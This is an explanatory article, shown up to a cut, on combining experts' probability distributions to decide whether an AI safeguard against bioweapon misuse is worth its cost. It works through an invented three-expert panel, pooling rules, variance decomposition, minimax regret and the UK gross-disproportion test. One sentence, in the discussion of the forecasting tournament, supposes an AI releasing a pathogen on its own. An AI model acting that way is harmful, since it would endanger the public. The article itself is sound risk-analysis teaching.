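# Combining Experts' Probability Distributions for the Effectiveness of AI Safeguards

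## The decision, the experts' distributions and the example used throughout

In a risk analysis, an analyst combines experts' probability distributions to turn several people's uncertain estimates of one quantity into a single estimate that a decision-maker can use. This is needed when data are scarce and the stakes are high, as is now the case with artificial intelligence (AI). A company that develops a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems), or a regulator who oversees the company, has to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The safeguard might be a filter that stops the model from helping with the synthesis of a virus, or tighter control over who may use the model. The decision depends on the *risk removed*, which is how much the safeguard lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe. The annual probability that remains with the safeguard in place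 is the *residual risk*.

No record of past events can supply the figure. A catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a century, and one with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000,000 almost certainly won't occur in that time, so even a hundred years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone choose between the two numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reviews the other kinds of evidence. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely or how harmful its use would be. Incident reports are selective and often lack detail about the AI system's role. That leaves expert judgement, which is slow to collect, open to bias and dependent on the evidence the experts have seen. The EU AI Act, California's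 SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit all call for risk assessments but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, largely leave the method undefined.

Experts can disagree widely on such questions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, although their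 median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial".

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median fell to 0.4% if, in that scenario, AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's refusals) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The difference between the medians, 0.85 percentage points a year, need not match any single expert's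 estimate of the risk removed, and it doesn't show how much the experts' estimates varied.

An analyst who holds several such answers can keep them separate and work out what follows from each. The alternative is a *pool*, or pooling rule, a formula that turns several expert distributions into one:

- The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities.
- The logarithmic pool takes a geometric average of their probability densities and rescales it.
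- Quantile averaging averages their values at each probability level.
- Cooke's classical model gives the experts performance weights, according to their results on questions with known answers.

The experts may also talk until they agree on one distribution, a group consensus.

### How a judgement becomes a distribution

Elicitation is the structured questioning by which an analyst obtains a probability distribution from a person. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) explains why the structure is needed. Empirical evidence is often limited, so assessors must turn to experts, but psychologists have found that unaided expert judgement is often biased. In AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure in which each expert receives the full risk model and background material,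 gives a first estimate with written reasons, discusses the disagreements, and then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.

Experts usually state a few quantiles rather than draw a whole curve. A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity has a given probability of falling below. An expert thinks the quantity has a 5% chance of falling below her 5th percentile and a 50% chance of falling below her median. TU Delft's *How to construct experts' distributions*, part of a course on Cooke's method, uses the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

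The analyst then fits a distribution to these points. Suppose an expert gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the risk removed. The middle value is about 6.6 times the lowest, and the highest is 6.6 times the middle. This suggests a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal curve are 1.645 standard deviations from its centre. The base-10 logarithm of 6.6 is 0.82, so the standard deviation is 0.82 / 1.645 = 0.5 in log10 units, where one unit is a factor of ten. The fitted distribution therefore has a median of 1 in 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5 log10 units.

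Three numbers do not determine the whole curve, though. The fit also supplies the *tail*, here mainly large values of the risk removed, and a different family of curves through the same three points would give a different tail. A careful analyst shows the result to the expert and asks for corrections. The numbers also need checking. In the exercise behind *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert seems to have overlooked the baseline value and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave identical estimates for all the benchmark tasks tied to a risk factor, although harder tasks should have meant more help for attackers. The experts also disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability has a ceiling. That ceiling is too high to limit disagreement about a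 yearly probability near one in a million.

Calibration is the match between an expert's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. If a well-calibrated expert answers a hundred questions, about ninety of the true values lie between her 5th and 95th percentiles. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, and physicists have done this too. The published confidence intervals for a physical constant missed the present best value for more than two decades, as shown in a figure redrawn from Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) in US National Academies material on elicitation.

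Knowing a subject does not guarantee accurate forecasts about it either. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. The median virologist expected 30% of the novices to complete all three tasks with the internet alone and 40% with language models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closer, with medians of 8% and 16%. This was a single trial with small groups of forecasters, and it tested their central guesses more than the calibration of their ranges. It still provides a check on the forecasts, and no comparable check is available for the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

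### Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion

An estimate of the risk removed has to be weighed against the cost, and British safety law has a well-known rule for doing this. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a claim brought by the widow of a man killed in a mining accident, which reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that a section of underground roadway collapsed on Mr Edwards, and that the National Coal Board argued that shoring it up would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave the owner an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from a legal-advice charity, the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

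Lord Justice Asquith explained that the phrase requires the owner to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if he shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its practice on this judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") contrasts the test with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the cost. Under gross disproportion, the firm must adopt the measure unless it can show that the cost far exceeds the benefits. HSE's extreme examples are spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, which is grossly disproportionate, and spending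 £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which plainly is not. Most decisions involve no calculation, because inspectors compare a firm's measures with established good practice. HSE reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for unclear cases, often in high-hazard industries or with new technology that could have serious consequences, and treats the result as only one consideration among several.

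The number of times cost may exceed benefit before a safeguard stops being required is the *disproportion factor*. In its guidance to inspectors HSE holds that the factor should rise with the risk, but it has no formula for it. Nor does HSE take account of whether a particular firm can afford the measure. In symbols, with F for the factor, a firm may leave a safeguard out only if

cost > F × expected loss averted.

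The test's legal basis is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. It also reports criticism of the test from Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment in the later case of Baker.

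In AI the test is still a proposal. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that emerging safety practices for frontier models often fit badly with established risk management. Developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra precautions begin. Jackson and colleagues object that these thresholds cannot show whether a precaution is proportionate to the threat. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to adopt reasonable practicability from other industries. They note that if a model might cause an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite, however small the chance. They expect the principle to ease this difficulty, since it lets whoever is responsible for the risk deploy a system once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. But this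 works only if the loss is given a finite value, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss.

### Why the test needs the mean

Whether a catastrophe happens next year is a matter of chance, and the experts' distributions describe their uncertainty about how probable it is. For example, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The range expresses his uncertainty about that probability.

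A bag of ten coins shows how the two combine. Nine of the coins come up heads on average once in 1,000,000 tosses, and the tenth once in 1,000. If someone draws a coin at random and tosses it once, the chance of heads is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000. This is the mean of the ten coins' probabilities of heads. The median is 1 in 1,000,000.

If heads stands for a catastrophe that a safeguard would have prevented, at a loss of $1 trillion, the expected loss averted is about $101 million. An analyst who used the median would get $1 million and miss nearly all of the benefit, because almost all of it comes from the one unusual coin. For any distribution, if the loss is fixed, the expected loss averted equals the loss times the mean of the risk removed, whatever the median is.

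Under this rule, unlikely extremes can dominate the answer. In Righetti's estimates of how many people an epidemic would kill, most of his sources implied averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths. The mean is still the right input for a test of expected loss, even though it is the number that depends most on the part of the curve that experts know least about.

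Means and medians can also differ across a group of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. This gap comes from disagreement between respondents, whereas the gap in the coin example comes from one person's uncertainty. A panel of experts who are each uncertain and also disagree with one another has both kinds of gap.

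### The invented panel

All later calculations use an invented panel of three experts, A, B and C, and an imaginary safeguard. The unknown quantity is the amount by which this one safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Each expert gives a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units, and the distributions differ only in their medians.

| Expert | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Expected loss averted per year |
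|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.94 × 10⁻⁶ | $1.94 million |
| B | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100,000 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.94 × 10⁻⁵ | $19.4 million |
| C | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.94 × 10⁻³ | $1.94 billion |

The catastrophe kills 100,000 people. The panel values each death at $10 million, so the catastrophe costs $1 trillion, not counting illness or economic damage. The $10 million is a round figure of the usual size; Righetti used about $8.75 million. The safeguard costs $500 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 1, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it is worth its cost if the mean reduction in risk is at least 1 in 2,000 a year, which lies between the means of B and C.

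The spacing is deliberately uneven. A and B are a factor of ten apart and their ranges overlap, but C's 5th percentile lies above B's 95th, so C is almost certain that the value lies in a range that A and B consider very unlikely. The width of each distribution is realistic, because a lognormal through the two ends of Righetti's 90% range would have a standard deviation of about 0.56.

Every mean in the table is 1.94 times its median because a lognormal is symmetrical only on the logarithmic scale. One standard deviation up multiplies the median by 3.16, which adds 2.16 medians. One standard deviation down divides it by 3.16 and takes away only 0.68 of a median. The high values therefore pull the average up by more than the low values pull it down. For the exact figure, let σ be the standard deviation in natural logarithms, 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.151, and write the quantity as the median times exp(σZ),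 where Z is a standard normal variable. The average of exp(σZ) is exp(σ²/2), so

mean = median × exp(1.151² / 2) = median × exp(0.663) = median × 1.94.

The multiplier is the same for all three experts because their distributions have the same width. Each mean is at about the 72nd percentile of its distribution, and the top 5% of each distribution contributes about 31% of the mean. The multiplier grows quickly with the width. If an expert had given the same median but a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, her mean would have been 14 times the median, and the expected benefit of the safeguard would have been about seven times the value in the table.

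## Deciding whether to combine the experts at all

In the invented panel, C's median is a thousand times A's. One of them may have misread the question, or they may have incompatible beliefs about how an attacker would obtain a virus. A pool gives the same answer either way, because it uses only the experts' distributions. An analyst therefore has to find out why the experts differ before deciding whether to combine their distributions.

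### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

A short calculation shows how much the disagreement matters. In log10 units the three medians are −6, −5 and −3, and their average is −4.67. Their squared distances from that average are 1.78, 0.11 and 2.78. The mean of these three numbers, 1.56, is the variance between the experts. The variance within each expert's own distribution is 0.5² = 0.25. If someone picks one of the three experts at random and then draws a value from her distribution, the variance of the result is the sum:

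total variance = 1.56 + 0.25 = 1.81.

Disagreement makes up 1.56 / 1.81 of the total variance, or about 86%. Finding out which expert is right would therefore remove most of the uncertainty, while research that only made each expert certain of her own median would remove little of it. The share is this high mainly because of C. In a panel of only A and B, disagreement and the experts' own uncertainty would each contribute a variance of 0.25, so disagreement would make up half of the total.

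The calculation assumes the experts' ranges are wide enough, but experts are often overconfident. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on his 2014 PNAS paper, Morgan cites 21 studies with over 10,000 questions that generally found overconfidence. If each panel member should have given a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the share due to disagreement would fall to 61%. The calculation also uses only three medians. An analyst who treats the medians as a sample from a larger group of experts would divide the sum of the squared distances by two instead of three, which raises the share to 90% if the standard deviations stay at 0.5. Disagreement accounts for the larger share under each of these assumptions, but the percentage doesn't show why the experts disagree.

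### Why experts differ, and what to do about it

Experts sometimes answer different questions. The participants in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, thought that misunderstandings of the questionnaire might have affected their answers. They also wanted an "I don't know" option, which they regarded as very different from "very low confidence". *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* describes a subtler mistake, in which an expert may report how much outcomes vary from patient to patient when the analyst wants to know how uncertain the expert is about the average. Using words to express probabilities can cause even more misunderstanding. Morgan reports that when members of a senior committee of science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put numbers on the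 word "likely", the lowest probability they would attach to it varied by four orders of magnitude.

"Risk removed" is also ambiguous. Expert A may assume that the filter is added to identity checks and refusals by the model, while C may assume that it is the only safeguard. The analyst can resolve this by clarifying the question and asking again, which would also be necessary for the expert in the cybersecurity exercise who seems to have overlooked the baseline.

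Splitting the estimate into two factors helps show where the experts disagree. The risk removed equals the annual probability of a catastrophe without the filter times the fraction of that risk the filter prevents. Suppose A puts these at 1 in 100,000 and 10%, while C puts them at 1 in 500 and 50%. These figures reproduce their medians, but the experts differ by a factor of 200 on the probability of a catastrophe and only by a factor of 5 on the filter's effectiveness. Discussing only the filter would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

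Experts may also hold different evidence. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer seems to conflict with a research group's work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but discounts it, for instance because of doubts about how the group calibrates its instrument. If experts have forgotten or not seen some evidence, it should be shared with them so that they can answer again. Sharing isn't always possible with AI safeguards, because a company may keep its test results confidential and details about pathogens may be dangerous to spread. The argument for pooling is strongest in these cases, because combining the experts' judgements is then the only way to use what each of them knows.

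A third possibility is that the experts have different causal models. A might believe that novices fail at the laboratory work whatever they have read, so a filter on text prevents little. C might believe that missing knowledge is the main obstacle. The truth then probably lies near one of their estimates rather than halfway between them, and the analyst should keep the two estimates separate. Morgan also describes an alternative that John Evans and colleagues used to estimate the cancer risk from formaldehyde. They built a probability tree whose branches were rival models of the biology, and each expert judged how likely each model was to be correct. Each expert's distribution then allows for the chance that her preferred model is wrong. C might give A's model a probability of 30%, for example, which would bring C's distribution closer to A's without anyone averaging the two.

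Experts who have the same evidence and use the same model can still weigh the evidence differently, and more documents and clearer wording won't settle this. Averaging their answers may cancel some of their individual errors, though not the ones they share, and testing them on questions with known answers may show whose judgement is better. Some researchers would still keep the experts' answers separate. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, treats large differences as possible signs of distinct schools of thought and suggests analysing how each school affects the assessment.

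In the invented panel, the overlap between A and B suggests that they weigh similar evidence differently, while the gap between them and C suggests that C used a different model or misread the question. The analyst would have to ask the experts to confirm either explanation.

### The case against a single distribution

*When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996), an essay in a climate journal, objects that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Ten scientists who learned the same model from the same textbook provide little more information than one of them would, but a pool with equal weights gives them ten times the weight of one scientist.

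The way analysts recruit experts makes this worse. Morgan points out that analysts choose experts who together cover all the major views in the field, rather than a representative sample as in an opinion poll. A view held by a small minority may therefore have one expert on the panel, and a majority view perhaps two. The share of experts holding a view is thus a poor guide to how common that view is in the field, and an even poorer guide to whether it is true.

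When experts' estimates are averaged, the decision can depend on how many people on the panel hold each view. The plain average of the three experts' expected benefits is $654 million a year, more than the safeguard's cost of $500 million. If the analyst adds a fourth expert who agrees with A in every respect, the average drops to $491 million and the safeguard is no longer worth its cost, even though nobody has learned anything new about viruses or filters. The number of experts who hold a view does carry some information if they reached it independently, but an analyst who relies on this has to show that they did.

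Morgan generally advises displaying the range of experts' judgements rather than combining them. If the experts use very different models of the science, he adds, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". He rules out combining when the result will go into a non-linear model, in which the output doesn't change in proportion to the input.

He also doubts that every topic has experts who can predict it, and he thinks such experts become harder to find as the answer depends less on natural science and more on how individuals and societies behave. An example is how many people will try to start an epidemic. If nobody on the panel can predict this, neither pooling their distributions nor showing them separately will provide the knowledge they lack.

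Combining forecasts into a single number can hide disagreement between groups, as it would in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, 14 of them experts on biological risk. In the closing survey, the median probability that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. The arithmetic average of the two medians is about 0.5%. The geometric average is 0.1%, which is ten times the superforecasters' median and a tenth of the biorisk experts'. A median over all respondents would almost completely hide the biorisk experts' view, since only 7 of them completed that survey, compared with 73 superforecasters.

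Seven people's forecasts, made before ChatGPT was released, are a weak basis for any claim about what biorisk experts believe. Williams warns against treating the participants as representative, because the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk and eight of the original 14 were graduate students.

It isn't clear why the two groups differed so much. They gave similar answers about some specific routes to disaster. The median biorisk expert expected 0.5 events by 2050 in which a pathogen escapes from a laboratory and kills more than 1,000 people, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. For biological weapons that kill more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero and the superforecasters' medians were slightly higher. Yet the experts' median for extinction was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not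 have connected their overall estimates to the specific routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on its own. The first explanation would call for another round of questions, while the second would call for separate treatment. We can't tell from the tournament which is right, because the organisers asked only for numbers on extinction from pathogens, fearing that written reasons would spread dangerous information.

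### Twelve experts on fine particles

The EPA faced the same choice when it estimated the benefits of cleaner air. Avoided deaths made up 85% to 95% of the monetary benefits in its main reviews of the Clean Air Act, and the benefits estimate depended on how strongly fine particles (PM2.5) affect mortality. The consultancy Industrial Economics questioned 12 experts, chosen by peer nomination, for its *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006). They were eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine.

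The consultants dealt with misread questions and missing evidence before asking for any numbers. They tested the questions on EPA scientists, gave every expert the same book of background material and held a workshop on the key studies. They then interviewed each expert for about eight hours. Each expert gave five percentiles for the percentage by which annual adult deaths would fall if the average concentration of particles fell by one microgram per cubic metre. The highest of the 12 medians, 1.6%, was little more than twice the lowest, 0.7%.

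Even after this preparation, the 12 curves did not all describe the same quantity. Seven experts preferred to give a distribution that assumed particles cause deaths, and stated separately how probable they thought this was. The other five included their doubts about causation in the curve. The distinction made little difference for most experts, since ten of the 12 put the probability of a causal link at 90% or more. But expert K put it at 35%. If there is no causal link, the benefit is zero, so K's full distribution has 65% of its probability at zero. Its median is therefore zero, and its mean is 35% of the mean of the curve he gave. An analyst who averaged the 12 curves without adjusting them would have left out most of K's doubt.

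In June 2006 the consultants brought the experts together again and showed them everyone's answers without names, but didn't press for agreement. Four experts revised something afterwards, and only one changed his percentiles. The experts had relied on the same core long-term studies, so the remaining disagreement can't be explained much by some experts lacking evidence that others had. Industrial Economics attributes the variation to different views of how uncertain those studies were and how strong the evidence of causation was, and in one case to the shape of the curve that relates particles to deaths.

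The EPA kept the experts' distributions separate. In its analysis of the particle standards it adopted that year, it calculated the benefits once with each expert's distribution and published the 12 results side by side. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) lists Morgan among the elicitation's six reviewers.

The consultants pooled the distributions once, to see how much the result depended on each expert, and found that no single expert changed it by more than 8%. By contrast, dropping C from the invented panel would lower the average expected benefit by 98%. The particle study is good evidence that an agency can keep experts' distributions separate through to a published analysis, but it is a weak test of what happens when experts disagree widely.

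### Reaching a decision with the experts kept separate

An analyst can keep the experts separate by running the whole cost test once for each of them. If every run gives the same result, the decision-maker can act on it, and nobody has to judge which expert is right. For the invented panel, this happens if the safeguard costs less than $1.94 million a year, when even A would want it, or more than $1.94 billion a year, when even C would not. At $500 million, C is in favour and A and B are against. The decision-maker then needs a rule, preferably one that she states before she sees which decision it leads to.

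A worst-case rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the choice can depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the manager counts her total expected loss, which is the cost of the safeguard plus the expected damage from whatever risk remains. If C also expects the highest residual risk, the worst outcome is to go without the safeguard and find that C was right. Under the rule, she should then buy it at any price up to $1.94 billion. If she instead counts only the change from her present position, the worst result of buying is a net loss of $498 million, which occurs if A is right. The worst result of not buying is zero, so under the same rule she should not buy.

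Minimax regret avoids this ambiguity. An option's regret under one expert is how far it falls short of the best available option if that expert is right. The manager finds each option's greatest regret across the experts and picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. The table below includes a cheaper version of the safeguard that removes 80% as much risk and costs $420 million a year.

| Option | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Regret if C is right | Greatest regret |
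|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguard | $498 million | $481 million | 0 | $498 million |
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | $1,440 million | $1,440 million |
| Cheaper version | $418 million | $404 million | $308 million | $418 million |

The manager buys the full safeguard if the only alternative is no safeguard, but she buys the cheaper version if it is also available.

Both rules depend heavily on the most extreme experts. B could change her median from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 without affecting any of these choices, but an expert who badly wants the safeguard can get it adopted by stating a large enough number. Neither rule prevents this, though the analyst can limit it by asking for reasons and questioning outlying answers closely.

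The decision-maker can instead weight each expert by how much she trusts them. If she gives C some weight and splits the rest equally between A and B, the safeguard is worth $500 million when C's weight is above about 25%. The verdict changes at this break-even weight, so she only has to decide whether C's weight is above or below it.

Defenders of pooling reply that she can't avoid weights by keeping the experts separate, because whatever she does will favour some of them over others. For a choice between two options this is largely right. Suppose she rejects the safeguard at $500 million and says that she has taken no side. With A and B weighted equally, her choice makes sense as a matter of expected loss only if C's weight is below a quarter. Minimax regret also has weights hidden in it. It favours the full safeguard over none when C's expected benefit minus the cost is greater than the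 cost minus A's expected benefit, in other words when

cost < (A's expected benefit + C's expected benefit) / 2 = $971 million.

Someone who gave A and C half the weight each and B none would reach the same conclusion, and few people would defend those weights if they saw them written down.

The reply fails once there are three options. Let M be the expected benefit of the full safeguard under some set of weights, in millions of dollars. The cheaper version is better than nothing only if 0.8M > 420, which means M > 525. It is better than the full safeguard only if 0.8M − 420 > M − 500, which means M < 400. M cannot be both, so no weights on A, B and C would lead a manager who minimises expected loss to choose the cheaper version. Minimax regret still chooses it, because it limits how much worse her choice can turn out than the best option. Someone who judges safeguards by expected loss will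 count this choice against minimax regret, since the cheaper version costs more for each unit of risk it removes. A manager who has no basis for any set of weights may accept the extra cost in order to hedge.

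## Averaging probabilities: the linear pool

In the linear pool, the combined probability of any event is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. A manager who gives each expert a weight and compares the weighted average benefit with the cost is already using this method. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone and describe it as the usual way to combine whole distributions. The linear pool is also the last step of Cooke's classical model, and some models of AI cyber risk use it.

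### The formula and what follows from it

Write Fᵢ(x) for expert i's probability that the risk removed is at most x, and wᵢ for her weight. With n experts, the pool is

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x).

The linear pool is the distribution of the random draw in the earlier variance calculation, where we pick an expert with probability equal to her weight and then draw a value from her distribution. The probability that the draw exceeds any threshold, however far out in the tail, is therefore the weighted average of the probabilities the experts assign to exceeding it. The mean of the draw, μ, is likewise the weighted average of the experts' means.

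The variance takes one more step. If expert i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the average of the square of her values is σᵢ² + μᵢ². The pool's average square is the weighted average of these numbers, and subtracting μ² leaves

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. In the invented panel, disagreement makes up 86% of the variance on the log scale, as found earlier, but only 19% for the risk removed itself. The second share is lower because, in absolute terms, C's own range is wider than the gaps between the experts' means. An analyst who reports such a share should say which scale it refers to.

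If n experts are weighted equally, each has a weight of 1/n. Probabilities can't be negative, so the pooled chance of an extreme value is at least 1/n of the highest chance any expert gives it. If one of three experts gives a large value a 50% chance, the pooled chance is about 16.7% or more, even if the other two are certain it's impossible. The analyst would need more than 50 experts to get the pooled chance below 1%.

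People who worry about overlooked dangers will like this floor because it prevents a majority from outvoting one well-informed person's warning. But it also prevents a majority from outvoting a mistake. If C had actually agreed with A but accidentally written down an answer 1,000 times too high, her error would have multiplied the panel's pooled mean by 84.

### The panel with equal weights

| Chance that the risk removed exceeds | A | B | C | Linear pool |
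|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3% | 50% | almost 100% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 98% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 50% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.3% | 0.8% |

Each figure in the last column is the average of the three before it. The pool's median is just above 1 in 100,000, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the chance of exceeding 1 in 100,000 is just above a half. The mean is

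(1.94 × 10⁻⁶ + 1.94 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.94 × 10⁻³) / 3 = 6.5 × 10⁻⁴,

about 60 times the median. It gives the same expected benefit as before, $654 million a year.

C's distribution contributes 99% of the pooled mean. If A raised her median tenfold, the pooled mean would rise by less than 1%. If C kept her median but gave a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the pooled mean would rise sevenfold, to 4.7 × 10⁻³. The number used in the cost test therefore depends heavily on the upper tail of C's distribution, and that tail comes from the analyst's fit.

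The pool's 90% range runs from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 11,000, while each expert's own range covers a factor of 44. Most of the pool's probability lies in two humps, one around A and B and the other around C, so it isn't a compromise between the experts either. The values between B's 95th percentile and C's 5th have a combined probability of only about 3%, and a manager who planned for a figure in that gap would be relying on a value that no one on the panel expects.

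A single lognormal curve with the same mean and variance on the logarithmic scale would smooth out this awkward shape, but its mean is 2.6 × 10⁻³, four times the pool's and higher even than C's. The curve puts probability on values above anything C considers plausible, and these values dominate its mean. An analyst who needs the pool's mean should calculate it from the experts' own distributions.

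Equal weights have a good record in ordinary forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that simple averages of single-number forecasts are hard to beat, partly because nobody has to estimate the weights. It also reports a comparison in which the mean was more sensitive to outlying forecasts than the median or the mode. Much of this evidence comes from forecasts of quantities such as economic growth and unemployment, on which forecasters seldom differ by a factor of a thousand.

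Equal weights also require that the experts be equally credible and either independent of one another or dependent to the same degree, according to *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), a committee report on earthquake risk. The committee considers full independence virtually impossible because experts in one field use the same data and models.

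### Merging categories and adding evidence

Suppose one expert gives probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% that a safeguard removes a small, medium or large amount of risk, and another gives 10%, 40% and 50%. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. A manager who cares only whether the amount is large could ask both experts for that probability alone. They would answer 10% and 50%, and the average would still be 30%.

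Statisticians call this the marginalisation property. Pooling the detailed distributions and then merging categories gives the same result as merging the categories first and then pooling. The pooled probability of the tail therefore does not depend on how the analyst divides the scale into categories. The logarithmic pool lacks this property.

A weakness of the linear pool is that the result depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test of the safeguard gives a result that is nine times as likely if the risk removed is large as if it is not, and both experts accept this figure. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies her odds by nine. The expert who said 10% had odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 1, or 50%. The expert who said 50% moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. Their average is 70%. But if the analyst pools first, the starting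 probability is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The test raises these to 27 to 7, or 79%.

A pool is externally Bayesian if the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. The linear pool isn't, because the test result is also evidence about the experts. If the result has a 90% probability when the risk removed is large and a 10% probability when it isn't, the more sceptical expert gave the result an 18% chance and the other gave it 50%. Someone who treats the weights as probabilities that each expert is right would now change them from 50% each to 26.5% and 73.5%. With these weights, the experts' updated answers average 79%, and both procedures give the same answer.

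The inconsistency thus comes from keeping the same weights after the experts have updated. This objection is weak if the analyst chose the weights as degrees of trust and is willing to revise them. It is stronger if equal weights are a convention for treating everyone alike, as they often are, because the convention gives no reason to change them. An analyst who follows that convention can get either 70% or 79% by choosing when to pool, and should therefore fix the order of pooling and updating before anyone sees the test result.

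### Calibrated and overconfident experts

Averaging also changes how often the stated ranges contain the truth. Suppose the natural logarithm of an unknown quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each with a standard normal distribution. One expert knows the first part exactly and the other knows the second. Each correctly describes her uncertainty about the part she doesn't know, so her 90% range contains the truth 90% of the time. The pool's 90% range contains it 99% of the time.

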